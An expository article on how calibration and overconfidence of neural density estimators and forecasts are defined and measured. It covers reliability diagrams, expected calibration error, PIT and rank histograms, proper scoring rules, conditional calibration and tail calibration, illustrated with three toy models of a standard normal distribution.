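# Calibration of predictive distributions in deep learning: how overconfidence in density estimators is observed and measured

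## What it means for a predicted distribution to be calibrated

Predicted distributions are calibrated when their probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. If a weather service gives a 30% chance of rain on two hundred days and it rains on about sixty of them, those forecasts are calibrated. The idea comes from statistics and meteorology, and it matters for neural networks because many of them output a probability for every possible outcome instead of a single best guess. Language models do this for the next word, weather models for tomorrow's temperature, and networks trained on a physics simulator for the simulator's unknown constants. People who act on these probabilities need to know whether they are calibrated, which is hardest to check for rare outcomes because there are few cases to count.

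### Models that output distributions

A density estimator is a model that learns from samples how probability spreads over possible outcomes. For a continuous quantity, *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (Papamakarios, 2019) describes the density at a point as a measure of how often a process generates data near that point, per unit of volume. A density can be larger than 1 because only areas under the curve are probabilities. A neural density estimator is a neural network built to keep its total probability at exactly 1, so any probability it puts in the wrong place is missing from somewhere else.

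A conditional distribution estimator outputs a distribution over outcomes for each input. A language model can be treated as either a density estimator or a conditional distribution estimator. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat a base model (a language model trained only to predict text, before any instruction tuning) as a density estimator over whole documents and, when there is a prompt, as a set of conditional distributions over responses.

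Several designs are common in the research. An autoregressive language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the sentence. A normalizing flow transforms a simple density, such as a standard normal, into a more complicated one through an invertible function. Some networks for numerical targets output two numbers, which their designers treat as the mean and variance of a normal distribution.

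An ensemble combines several models. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2016) average the distributions of separately trained networks with equal weights, so the combined distribution is wider when the networks' predictions differ. For example, two distributions with means of 0 and 2, each with a variance of 1, combine into a mixture with a variance of 2. Weather services also use "ensemble" for a set of simulation runs from slightly different starting conditions, and take the share of runs in which an event happens as its probability.

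### Calibration and sharpness

Even for a yes-or-no event such as rain, calibration can be defined more or less strictly. Kalai and colleagues, following the statistician Philip Dawid, describe a range of definitions. A minimal one requires the average forecast to match the overall share of rainy days. Another requires the same match, but only on days when the forecast exceeded some threshold. Dawid's requirement, from 1982, is that for every probability *t*, it should rain on about a fraction *t* of the days when the forecast was *t*.

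Intervals are a natural way to check calibration for a quantity like temperature. An interval's coverage is the share of cases in which it contains the outcome, so calibrated 90% intervals have 90% coverage. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) distinguishes two definitions of calibration. Quantile calibration requires outcomes to fall below the predicted 10th percentile in 10% of all cases, and likewise for every other percentile. Distribution calibration is stricter, because it requires that among cases given the same predicted distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The difference matters in practice because averaging over all cases can hide errors. If a model's 90% intervals contain 82% of outcomes in summer and 98% in winter, coverage over a year with equal numbers of summer and winter cases is exactly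 90%, even though the forecasts are wrong in both seasons.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Sharpness is how concentrated a predicted distribution is, whether or not it is right. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. They illustrate the difference with an artificial weather example. Each day's outcome comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, around a mean that itself varies from day to day with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows the day's mean and issues the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the day and always issues the long-run distribution, a normal with variance 2. Over many days the outcomes follow that long-run distribution, so the climatological forecaster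 is calibrated even in the distribution sense, although its forecasts give no information about what distinguishes one day from another. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. The calibration condition is needed because halving a forecast's standard deviation always makes it sharper, even when the outcomes don't support the narrower distribution.

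### Log loss and KL divergence

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability (or density) that the model gave to what happened. In natural logarithms, an outcome to which the model gave 50% costs 0.69, and one to which it gave 1% costs 4.6. It is the usual training objective for all the designs above. For a network that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) gives the loss on an outcome $y$ as

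$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The first term of the loss favours a small variance, and the second penalises errors, more heavily the smaller the variance. If the network outputs the same variance for a group of cases, the average loss over the group is lowest when that variance equals the average squared error. The objective therefore pushes the network towards variances that match the size of its errors, at least on the training data.

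Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model's distribution $q$ lies from the true distribution $p$. It is the average of $\log p(x) - \log q(x)$ over outcomes $x$ drawn from $p$, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Papamakarios interprets it, with base-2 logarithms, as the average number of bits a data compressor wastes by using $q$ when the data come from $p$.

The average log loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the true distribution. So without knowing the true distribution, we can tell which of two models is closer to it in KL divergence by checking which has the lower average log loss on a large enough set of fresh data.

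A predicted distribution that is closer to the truth is not necessarily better calibrated, though. Kuleshov and Deshpande show that the average log loss splits into a calibration term and a remainder, which is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the forecast is known. A model can do well on the remainder and badly on calibration. Delaunoy (2024) gives a small example in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, where several kinds of network infer physical constants from a simulated falling feather. One network had an average log density of 1.55 and another 0.897, so the first was closer to the truth in KL divergence. A calibration test on 1,000 simulated cases rejected the first network (p = 0.000033) but not the second (p = 0.22). As Delaunoy notes, failing to reject proves little, so the second network may well have been miscalibrated too.

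### What "overconfident" means

Researchers usually call a predicted distribution overconfident when it is too narrow, so that outcomes fall outside its intervals more often than stated. In an example from Kuleshov and Deshpande, a Bayesian neural network forecasts a time series, and half of the points fall outside its 90% interval. An underconfident distribution is too wide, so outcomes fall inside its intervals more often than stated.

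In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) study networks that infer the parameters of scientific simulators. They call an estimator conservative if its regions contain the true parameters at least as often as stated. They argue that scientists should much prefer errors on that side, because a region that is too small can exclude a true value and send research in the wrong direction, while one that is too large only fails to exclude a false value. Measures of how close an approximation is to the true distribution can miss this difference entirely. The paper illustrates this with a classifier that distinguishes samples of an approximate distribution from samples of the true one. Its score is 0.5 if the two distributions are indistinguishable and 1 if they do not overlap, and it is 0.7 both for an approximation that is too narrow and for one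 that is too wide.

The same sense applies to text, with entropy in place of width. A language model's entropy is its average log loss on text it generated itself. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines a model as calibrated when its entropy equals its log loss on human text. In the paper's usage, an underconfident model has too much entropy and writes incoherently, while an overconfident one has too little and repeats itself.

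Other authors define overconfidence for the probability of a single event. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022) calls a classifier that gives a class a probability of 0.7 overconfident if fewer than 70 in 100 such predictions come true, and underconfident if more do. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, likewise call a prediction over-confident if it is above the true expected outcome and under-confident if it is below. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) instead calls a model over-confident when its probabilities are too extreme, meaning too high when they are above one half and too low when they are below it.

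These conventions conflict for rare events, though each label is correct under its own definition. Suppose a flood follows 2% of the forecasts that gave it a 1% chance. Those forecasts are underconfident by Feng and Tang's definition, because 1% is less than 2%, but overconfident by the too-extreme convention, because 1% is too close to zero. If the 1% came from a predicted distribution of water levels that was too narrow, that distribution is also overconfident.

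A single document can use "over-confident" in two conflicting senses. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a user guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), calls forecasts over-confident when they give common events too much probability and rare events too little. It also calls the model over-confident that an event will occur when the probabilities it gives are low but still too high.

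For single events, meteorology has the clearer terms "over-forecasting" and "under-forecasting", which the ECMWF guide illustrates with rain. Over-forecasting means giving an event a higher probability than the frequency with which it happens, as when rain follows a forecast of 100% on only 80% of occasions. Under-forecasting is the reverse, as when rain follows a forecast of 60% on 90% of occasions. A model that spreads too much probability over rare events therefore has an *underconfident distribution* and *over-forecasts* those events. Someone who calls such a model "overconfident about rare events" means that it over-forecasts them, but a reader used to the first definition will understand the opposite.

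### Three wrong models of one truth

A small example keeps the possible errors apart. Let the truth be a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and take three models of it:

- Model A is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.
- Model B is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.
- Model C is a mixture, 99% the true distribution and 1% a uniform distribution from −50 to 50.

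Model A is overconfident. Its peak is twice as tall as the true distribution's, and its curve drops below the true one at about 0.7 on either side of the centre and stays below it. Its tails (the parts of the distribution made up of rare or extreme outcomes) are therefore too thin, so it assigns too little probability to every extreme event.

Model B's density is half the true density at the centre and exceeds it everywhere beyond about 1.4, so its tails are too fat. The model is underconfident and assigns too much probability to extreme events, but most of the excess goes to values such as 2 or 3, which the true distribution does occasionally produce.

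Model C's error is harder to see on an ordinary plot, because its curve is only about 1% lower than the true density at the centre. The model also has a flat floor of height 0.0001 that extends to 50 on both sides of zero. As a result, roughly 0.9% of its draws land more than 5 away from zero, compared with fewer than one in a million under the true distribution. This is off-support mass, the probability a model gives to outcomes that the true process never, or almost never, produces. It raises Model C's standard deviation to about 3, larger than Model B's, even though Model C closely matches the true density wherever data are likely to appear. Model C can correctly be called underconfident, but that term doesn't indicate that the excess probability is on near-impossible values.

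For text, Kalai and colleagues divide plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training distribution gives the errors no probability. Any probability the model gives to the errors is therefore off-support mass, and its total is the model's error rate. A well-calibrated model can still have a high error rate. Suppose a model has no information about the birthdays of a large group of people, and gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance for each person. Its forecasts of 1 in 365 are right about once in 365 times, so they are calibrated, yet more than 99% of the probability is on false statements. Like those of the climatological forecaster, these forecasts are calibrated for someone who knows nothing about the individual case, but far from the truth about that case.

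The tail of a language also differs from the tail of a bell curve because it consists of an enormous number of very improbable sentences that together carry a large share of the total probability. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, contrast a sentence about a park pond filled with Diet Coke with a string of half-English nonsense. Probably neither had been written before, but the first is far more likely to appear in English. A good model has to distinguish them without any past occurrences of either to count.

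The models that LeBrun and colleagues trained gave too little probability to genuine sentences, with the largest shortfall for the rarest ones, and too much to ill-formed strings. None of the three toy models behaves like this. Model C comes closest, but it removes the same 1% from every part of the true curve, so its proportional shortfall is no larger for rare genuine events than for common ones. Describing an error as "too much probability on rare events" is therefore incomplete without specifying whether those events actually happen.

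Outside toy examples, researchers usually can't observe the true distribution, because each situation produces only one outcome. Gneiting and colleagues call the true distribution behind a forecast hypothetical for this reason. Researchers therefore either build a true distribution that they can compute or sample from, such as an artificial language or a simulator, or pool many forecasts and compare the predicted probabilities with the outcomes across the pool.

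## How calibration is measured across a whole distribution

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is fairly simple for a yes-or-no event, because each forecast is a single number. A forecast of a quantity such as temperature is a whole distribution, so researchers have to choose which of its features to compare with the outcomes, and every choice leaves some errors undetected.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

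A reliability diagram plots how often an event happened against its forecast probability. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, forecasts that are too high lie below it, and forecasts that are too low lie above it. Neural networks output a slightly different probability for nearly every case, so researchers usually group the forecasts into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and plot one point per bin.

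Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ forecasts, with average forecast $\bar f_k$ and observed frequency $\bar y_k$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\bar f_k - \bar y_k\right|.$$

An ECE of 0.05 means that the binned forecasts miss the observed frequencies by 5 percentage points on average. ECE averages absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether the model's forecasts are too high or too low.

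Binning biases ECE in both directions. Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose half the forecasts in a bin are 62% and half are 68%, but the event occurs 68% of the time in the first group and 62% of the time in the second. The average forecast and the observed frequency are both 65%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Bins with few forecasts inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns a probability of 70% to each of 20 cases, the observed frequency will differ from 70% by about 8 points on average by chance, and ECE counts the absolute value of that difference as calibration error.

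In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores resembled those of a real image classifier. Across a million simulated test sets, ECE with the usual 15 equal-width bins was systematically large, even though the true error was zero. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased results. The researchers also used ECE to choose among three methods of correcting the probabilities of ten real classifiers. Choices based on standard ECE matched those based on their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers, compared with seven for a variant that uses the largest number of equal-count bins for which the observed frequencies still rise from bin to bin.

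Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, fit the best non-decreasing curve to the outcomes instead of choosing bins, so the bins are in effect determined by the data. This works if higher forecasts correspond to higher frequencies.

No estimator of ECE works for every model and distribution, however much data there is, because the true frequency could jump up and down between neighbouring forecast values too quickly for a finite sample to show. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) give a precise version for squared ECE. If the model's forecasts can take any value near one half, then for every estimator and every sample size there are distributions on which the estimator's average is wrong by about 0.125 or more.

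Chatterjee and Barber propose sorting the cases by forecast and multiplying each case's error by its neighbour's:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i - f_i)(y_{i+1} - f_{i+1}),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. For a calibrated model the neighbouring errors are independent and average zero, so the products cancel. If the model over-forecasts in some range, both errors tend to be negative there and their product positive. On average this measure never exceeds the true squared error, and it comes close when the errors vary smoothly with the forecast.

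Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use part of the data to fit a function that corrects the model's probabilities, then measure how much the correction reduces a suitable loss on the rest. If the model is already calibrated, no correction can improve it. This estimate is also too low on average, because the fitted correction is never perfect. The same procedure can estimate overconfidence and underconfidence separately. With either of these newer measures, a clearly positive value is good evidence of miscalibration, but a value near zero could mean that the method missed the error.

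Machine-learning researchers took a renewed interest in calibration in 2017, when Chuan Guo and colleagues found that deep image classifiers were systematically overconfident. According to Berta and colleagues, later architectures only partly correct this. The 2017 test covered only the class that a classifier ranks first, which leaves most of the distribution unchecked. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives the example of a forecast that always assigns 40%, 30% and 30% to three classes whose true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%. The forecast passes the top-class test, even though the second class is the most common and the third is given three times its true frequency. A classifier that gives its first choice too much probability must give the other classes too little in total, because the probabilities add up to 1, but it may still give some of the rarest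 classes too much.

### PIT histograms and interval coverage

For a real-valued outcome $y$ and a predicted cumulative distribution $F$, the probability integral transform (PIT) is

$$p = F(y),$$

the predicted probability of a value at or below the one observed. An outcome at the predicted median has a PIT value of 0.5. If the forecasts are calibrated, 10% of PIT values fall below 0.1, another 10% fall between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so a histogram of them is flat apart from chance variation. For counts and other discrete outcomes, the PIT needs some added randomness before even perfect forecasts give a flat histogram.

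A U-shaped histogram suggests that the predicted distributions are too narrow, which leaves many outcomes in their tails, while a hump in the middle suggests that they are too wide. A histogram that slopes down from left to right suggests that the forecasts are too high, because outcomes land low in the predicted distributions.

The coverage of a central 90% interval is the share of PIT values between 0.05 and 0.95, so it contains part of the information in the PIT values. Coverage is easier to report, and it extends to several quantities at once through regions of highest predicted density, which matter for simulators. But a single coverage figure is a weak test, because intervals that are too high can miss many outcomes below them and few above, and still contain 90% of outcomes.

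The three wrong models of a standard normal distribution show what coverage can detect:

- Model A, the narrow one, has a 90% interval of ±0.82, which contains about 59% of outcomes.
- Model B, the wide one, has a 90% interval of ±3.29, which contains about 99.9%.
- Model C, which puts 1% of its probability on a flat floor from −50 to 50, has a 90% interval of ±1.69, which contains about 91%.

Model C's coverage is so close to 90% that a tester would need about 4,700 outcomes for the gap to reach two standard errors. A PIT histogram with 20 bins is little better at revealing the error. Each of the two outer bins should hold 5% of outcomes, and holds 21% under Model A, 0.05% under Model B and 4.6% under Model C. Model C's error becomes obvious only at levels that testers seldom check. Its 99% interval is ±3.4 instead of ±2.6, and its 99.5% interval is ±25.

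### Rank histograms and the spread-skill ratio

When a forecast is an ensemble of simulated outcomes instead of a formula, the equivalent of a PIT histogram is a rank histogram. The forecaster ranks each observation among the $m$ values in its ensemble, then counts how often each of the $m+1$ possible ranks occurs across all cases. If the observation behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the ensemble, every rank is equally likely.

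The observation therefore lies outside the range of an $m$-member ensemble in a fraction $2/(m+1)$ of cases. For a ten-member ensemble this is 18%, even if every member is a draw from the true distribution, so it would be overconfident to treat the range as certain to contain the outcome. Event probabilities estimated from the share of members in which the event occurs can be overconfident too. If an event has a 1% chance, a 50-member ensemble drawn from the true distribution will contain no instance of it about 60% of the time, and the forecast will then be 0%. As Resin and colleagues point out, such forecasts are right on average over all cases, but not among the cases that share a given forecast.

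The meteorologist Thomas Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that the shape of these histograms can mislead. A U shape usually suggests too little spread, but it can also come from bias that changes sign. Observations collect at the low end when an ensemble is too warm and at the high end when it is too cold, so an ensemble that is too warm in some conditions and too cold in others fills both ends. Errors in the observations can also distort the shape. A formal test also needs cases far enough apart in time and space to count as independent, since neighbouring stations on the same day provide much of the same information.

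The spread-skill ratio compares the size of an ensemble's spread with the size of its errors. In its usual form it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{average variance of the ensemble}}}{\sqrt{\text{average squared error of the ensemble mean}}}.$$

The ratio of spread to error is close to 1 for a large calibrated ensemble, and small ensembles need a correction. A ratio below 1 suggests that the distributions are too narrow, but a biased ensemble with the right spread also has a ratio below 1, because bias adds to the error. The ratio can also be close to 1 for a miscalibrated ensemble if too much spread in some cases offsets too little in others.

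The ratios for the three models are 0.5, 2 and about 3. Model C's ratio is the furthest from 1, although its coverage was the closest to the truth. The two measures disagree because variance weights each draw by its squared distance from the mean. Model C's ratio is also unstable in practice, because nearly two thirds of 50-member ensembles drawn from the model would contain no value more than 5 away from zero, and the ensembles that did contain one would dominate the average.

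### Proper scoring rules

PIT values and coverage measure calibration alone, so they don't reward a forecaster for being informative. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty based on what happened, and reflects both calibration and sharpness. The three most common are

- the log score, $-\log f(y)$ for a predicted density or probability $f$, which is the log loss under another name
- the Brier score for an event, $(q - y)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not
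- the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), $\int \left(F(t) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le t\}\right)^2 dt$, where the second term is 1 once the threshold $t$ has reached the outcome and 0 before that.

The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for the events "the outcome is at most $t$" over all thresholds $t$. It has the same units as the outcome. It also equals the average distance between the outcome and a draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two independent draws, so anyone who can sample from a model can estimate the CRPS without knowing the density.

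All three are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the event's true probability is $p$, the expected penalty for forecasting $q$ is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. The CRPS inherits the property because it is a sum of Brier scores. For the log score, the expected excess over the best possible score is the KL divergence, which is never negative. Some natural-looking penalties are improper. If the penalty were the plain distance $|q - y|$, a forecaster who believed in a 30% chance of rain would do best by forecasting 0%.

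Proper scores agree that the truth is best, but they can disagree about which of two wrong models is worse:

| Forecast | 90% interval coverage | Spread-skill ratio | Average log score | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 90% | 1 | 1.419 | 0.564 |
| Model A (too narrow) | 59% | 0.5 | 2.226 | 0.610 |
| Model B (too wide) | 99.9% | 2 | 1.737 | 0.656 |
| Model C (1% flat floor) | 91% | 3 | 1.428 | 0.565 |

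The log score ranks Model A last, while the CRPS ranks Model B last, because the log score rises steeply when an outcome falls where the model assigned very little density. The CRPS grows only about as fast as the outcome's distance from the prediction. For an outcome of 2, Models A and B have log scores of 8.2 and 2.1, but CRPS values of 1.7 and 1.2. Model C scores almost as well as the true distribution on both measures. Off-support mass worsens these averages only slightly, because outcomes rarely or never fall there and the only penalty comes from the small amount of probability missing elsewhere.

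Averages of proper scores can be split into parts. Gneiting and Resin write the average score as

$$\text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency. Discrimination is how much the forecasts would improve on that score after recalibration, and miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones.

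Suppose half of all days have a 10% chance of rain and the other half have a 50% chance, so it rains on 30% of days overall. A forecaster who always gives 30% is calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21, all of it from uncertainty. A second forecaster distinguishes the two types of day but gives 0% and 60%. Subtracting 0.04 for discrimination from the uncertainty of 0.21 and adding 0.01 for miscalibration gives a score of 0.18. Giving 10% and 50% would score 0.17. The second forecaster has a better score than the first despite being miscalibrated, so the Brier score alone doesn't show whether a forecaster is calibrated.

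The link with sharpness is clearest in the split of the CRPS that Kuleshov and Deshpande use. Let $Q$ be the actual distribution of outcomes among cases that received the forecast $F$. The expected score is then

$$\int (F(t) - Q(t))^2\,dt + \int Q(t)(1 - Q(t))\,dt.$$

If the forecasts are calibrated, $Q$ equals $F$, so the first term is zero and the second depends only on how spread out the forecast is. Among calibrated forecasters, the sharper one therefore has the better score. For a miscalibrated forecaster, the second term depends on the outcomes, not the forecast, so making the forecast narrower without adding information doesn't improve that term.

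### Errors that cancel

Gneiting and colleagues tested how strong a flat PIT histogram is as evidence of a good forecast by adding two forecasters to their artificial weather example. The "unfocused" forecaster knows the day's mean but issues an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. The other, adapted from an example of Hamill's, randomly issues a forecast centred half a unit too high, one centred half a unit too low, or one with the correct centre but a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. The table gives results over 10,000 simulated days.

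| Forecaster | 90% interval coverage | Average width of 90% interval | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

All four PIT histograms were essentially flat. Hamill's forecaster is wrong every day, but its errors almost cancel, so the cumulative frequencies of its PIT values stay within about 0.3 percentage points of those of a uniform distribution. The scores separate the ideal forecaster from the others only because all four forecast the same days. A CRPS of 0.61 means little on its own, because the ideal score is unknown outside a simulation.

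A second check on averages, called marginal calibration, detects some of these cases by comparing the average of all the predicted distributions with the overall distribution of outcomes. The climatological forecaster passes, but the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's both fail because the range of weather they predict over the whole period is too wide.

Passing both checks is still not enough. Gneiting and Resin construct a case with three ordered outcomes, which could be low, medium and high water. Three forecasts are equally common:

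| Forecast (low, medium, high) | Actual frequencies when given |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Averaged over the three rows, the forecast probability and the observed frequency are both one third for every outcome, and the PIT values are exactly uniform. But when the forecast for high water is 25%, high water occurs 40% of the time in the first row and 10% of the time in the second, so someone who relied on the first forecast would be badly underprepared. A reliability diagram for high water would miss both errors because it pools the two rows, and high water occurs 25% of the time across them.

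### Conditional calibration

The remedy is to check calibration within groups of cases. The strictest version that uses only the forecasts and outcomes is distribution calibration, which statisticians call auto-calibration. The water forecasts fail it in every row. Threshold calibration is weaker and considers one threshold at a time. For example, among all cases with a 20% forecast chance of exceeding 30 °C, the temperature should exceed 30 °C in 20%. Kuleshov and Deshpande use "quantile calibration" for the average condition behind the PIT, while Resin and colleagues use it for a stricter condition that must hold separately for each value of the predicted quantile.

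For a yes-or-no event, many of these definitions coincide because the forecast is a single number. For real-valued outcomes, Resin and colleagues consider auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check. A neural network almost never issues the same distribution twice, so there are no groups of identical forecasts to compare with outcomes. Checking threshold calibration takes a separate reliability diagram for every threshold, while PIT uniformity can be checked with one histogram. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) reports that PIT uniformity is the condition researchers assess most often. It treats the stricter conditions as preferable because forecasts that meet them generally get better proper scores.

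Since the climatological forecaster passes even the auto-calibration test, only a test that takes the inputs into account can show that it ignores them. One such test, the local PIT test, checks whether the PIT value has the same uniform distribution for every input, as it must if the forecasts are calibrated for every input. A tester can train a second model to predict from the inputs the probability that the PIT value will fall below, say, 0.5. If this probability reliably differs from 50% for some inputs on fresh data, the forecasts are miscalibrated there. On days when the true mean is 1, for example, 84% of the climatological forecaster's PIT values are above 0.5. The test has limited power because it can detect only the patterns that the second model can learn from the available cases.

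Calibration tests cannot provide an exact guarantee for every input without assumptions about the data. *PICPIs* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs from 2014 and 2021 that any interval with guaranteed coverage at almost every input, whatever the true distribution, must be too wide to be useful. An exact combination of pressure, humidity and wind, for example, almost never recurs, so the data contain at most one outcome for it. A guarantee that holds for all distributions must therefore allow for nearly any outcome at that input.

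Coverage can still be guaranteed on average over all inputs, or within sufficiently large groups. The standard method for guaranteeing average coverage over all inputs is conformal prediction, which sets the width of intervals from errors on held-out cases. The guarantee holds if the new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning their order carries no information.

Yang and colleagues group cases by the prediction instead of the input. They search for ranges of predicted probability that also contain the event's true frequency. Their algorithm accepts a range only if the observed frequency is inside it by a margin that allows for chance. With 10,000 cases in a range, a grid of 20 steps and a 5% chance of any error, the margin is about 0.06 on each side, so even with this much data the range must be at least 0.12 wide.

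In *CondUQ*, Wang, Wang and Zhan (2026) learn the groups from the inputs. A network sorts cases into a fixed number of classes so that the errors within each class look roughly normal, and they then use a large held-out set to estimate a separate error distribution for each class. They applied the method to satellite positioning errors, camera-pose estimates and the predictions of a world model (a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions). In all three, the modelled errors matched the observed ones much better than a single normal distribution did, though calibration errors can still cancel within a class.

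### Calibrating a generator from its samples

Many recent models, including diffusion models, produce samples but no usable formula for the density. The log score can't be computed for these models, but ranks, coverage and the CRPS need only samples. In *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators*, Wang, Tzeng and colleagues (2026) use the ranks to correct the model as well as to test it.

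Their method first shifts and stretches the samples to remove the average error in location and spread, which it estimates on one held-out set. On a second held-out set it draws $m$ samples for each case and computes a PIT value from the rank of the true outcome, with a random number to spread the values evenly within each rank. The distribution of these values gives a correction curve $\hat C$, where $\hat C(t)$ is approximately the share of PIT values at or below $t$. Ignoring a small adjustment for the number of samples, the corrected forecast is

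$$\tilde F(y) = \hat C(F(y)).$$

If the method were applied to Model A without the first step, the curve would show that 21% of outcomes fall in the lowest 5% of the model's predictive distribution. The method would then give samples in that range about four times their original weight.

This correction substantially improved calibration over the raw samples in simulations and on rainfall forecasts from WeatherBench 2, a public dataset for comparing weather forecasts. The finite-sample guarantee covers the randomised PIT values and holds only on average over cases, so the corrected distribution can still be too narrow for some inputs and too wide for others. The basic version only reweights the generator's samples, so it assigns zero probability to outcomes outside their range. Applications that depend on more extreme outcomes need the smoothed version, whose far tail depends on the smoothing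 as well as the data.

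## How calibration is measured for rare events

Rare events count for little in an average over all cases, so a model can score well and still be badly wrong about the tail. Model C, the mixture with the flat floor, puts 0.8% of its probability on values more than 10 from zero, while the true distribution produces such a value less than once in $10^{22}$ draws. Model C's density is at least 99% of the true density everywhere, so its log loss on any outcome exceeds the true distribution's by at most $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats (the unit of log loss in natural logarithms).

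A smaller floor is even harder to detect from the score. With 0.01% of the probability on the floor instead of 1%, the extra log loss is at most 0.0001 nats, but the model still assigns a probability of about 1 in 12,500 to values beyond 10. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that this problem affects every proper scoring rule. For each rule, some forecast has the wrong tail but an expected score arbitrarily close to the true distribution's. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, showed that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve the problem.

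### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues check calibration in the tail directly by choosing a high threshold $t$ and splitting each forecast into two parts: the probability that the outcome exceeds $t$, and the distribution of the outcome if it does. A forecast is tail calibrated if both parts are right.

The occurrence ratio tests the first part:

$$\frac{\text{number of outcomes above } t}{\text{sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding } t}.$$

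If a model gives a 2% chance of exceeding $t$ on each of 500 days, it forecasts 10 exceedances. If 4 happen, the ratio of observed to forecast exceedances is 0.4. A ratio below 1 means over-forecasting, and a ratio above 1 means under-forecasting.

The second part concerns severity. For each outcome $y$ above the threshold, the excess PIT is

$$\frac{F(y) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)},$$

the predicted probability of a value at or below $y$, given that the value exceeds $t$. These values should be uniform, like ordinary PIT values. In the formal definition, both conditions hold in the limit as $t$ approaches the highest possible outcome. In practice testers check a few finite thresholds, high enough to represent the tail but low enough to leave some data above them.

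For the three wrong models of a standard normal distribution, the long-run occurrence ratios are:

| Threshold | True chance of exceeding it | Model A (too narrow) | Model B (too wide) | Model C (1% flat floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 7 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 720 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.4 million | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 51 billion | 0.001 | 0.007 |

Model C looks almost right at a threshold of 1, but it forecasts about 4.5 times as many exceedances of 3 as occur, and almost 150 times as many of 4. It also overestimates severity. About 98% of the true values above 3 are below 4, and Model C gives all of these an excess PIT below 0.24 because most of its probability above 3 lies in the floor, at much larger values.

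A test needs few outcomes if it targets the region where the model is wrong, but that region is hard to identify. About 370 outcomes with no value beyond 10 are enough to reject Model C at the 5% level, while a test of its 90% interval's coverage would need about 4,700 to detect the error.

Neither condition is enough alone. A model that doubles every exceedance probability above some level has the right tail shape and fails only the occurrence condition. Allen and colleagues construct a "misinformed" forecaster with the opposite fault. Each outcome follows an exponential distribution whose rate varies from case to case, and the forecaster picks its rate at random from the same range, independently of the true one. Its exceedance probabilities are right on average, but the largest outcomes come from cases with a very low true rate. The forecaster has usually picked a higher rate for these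 cases, so the outcomes exceed the threshold by far more than it predicted.

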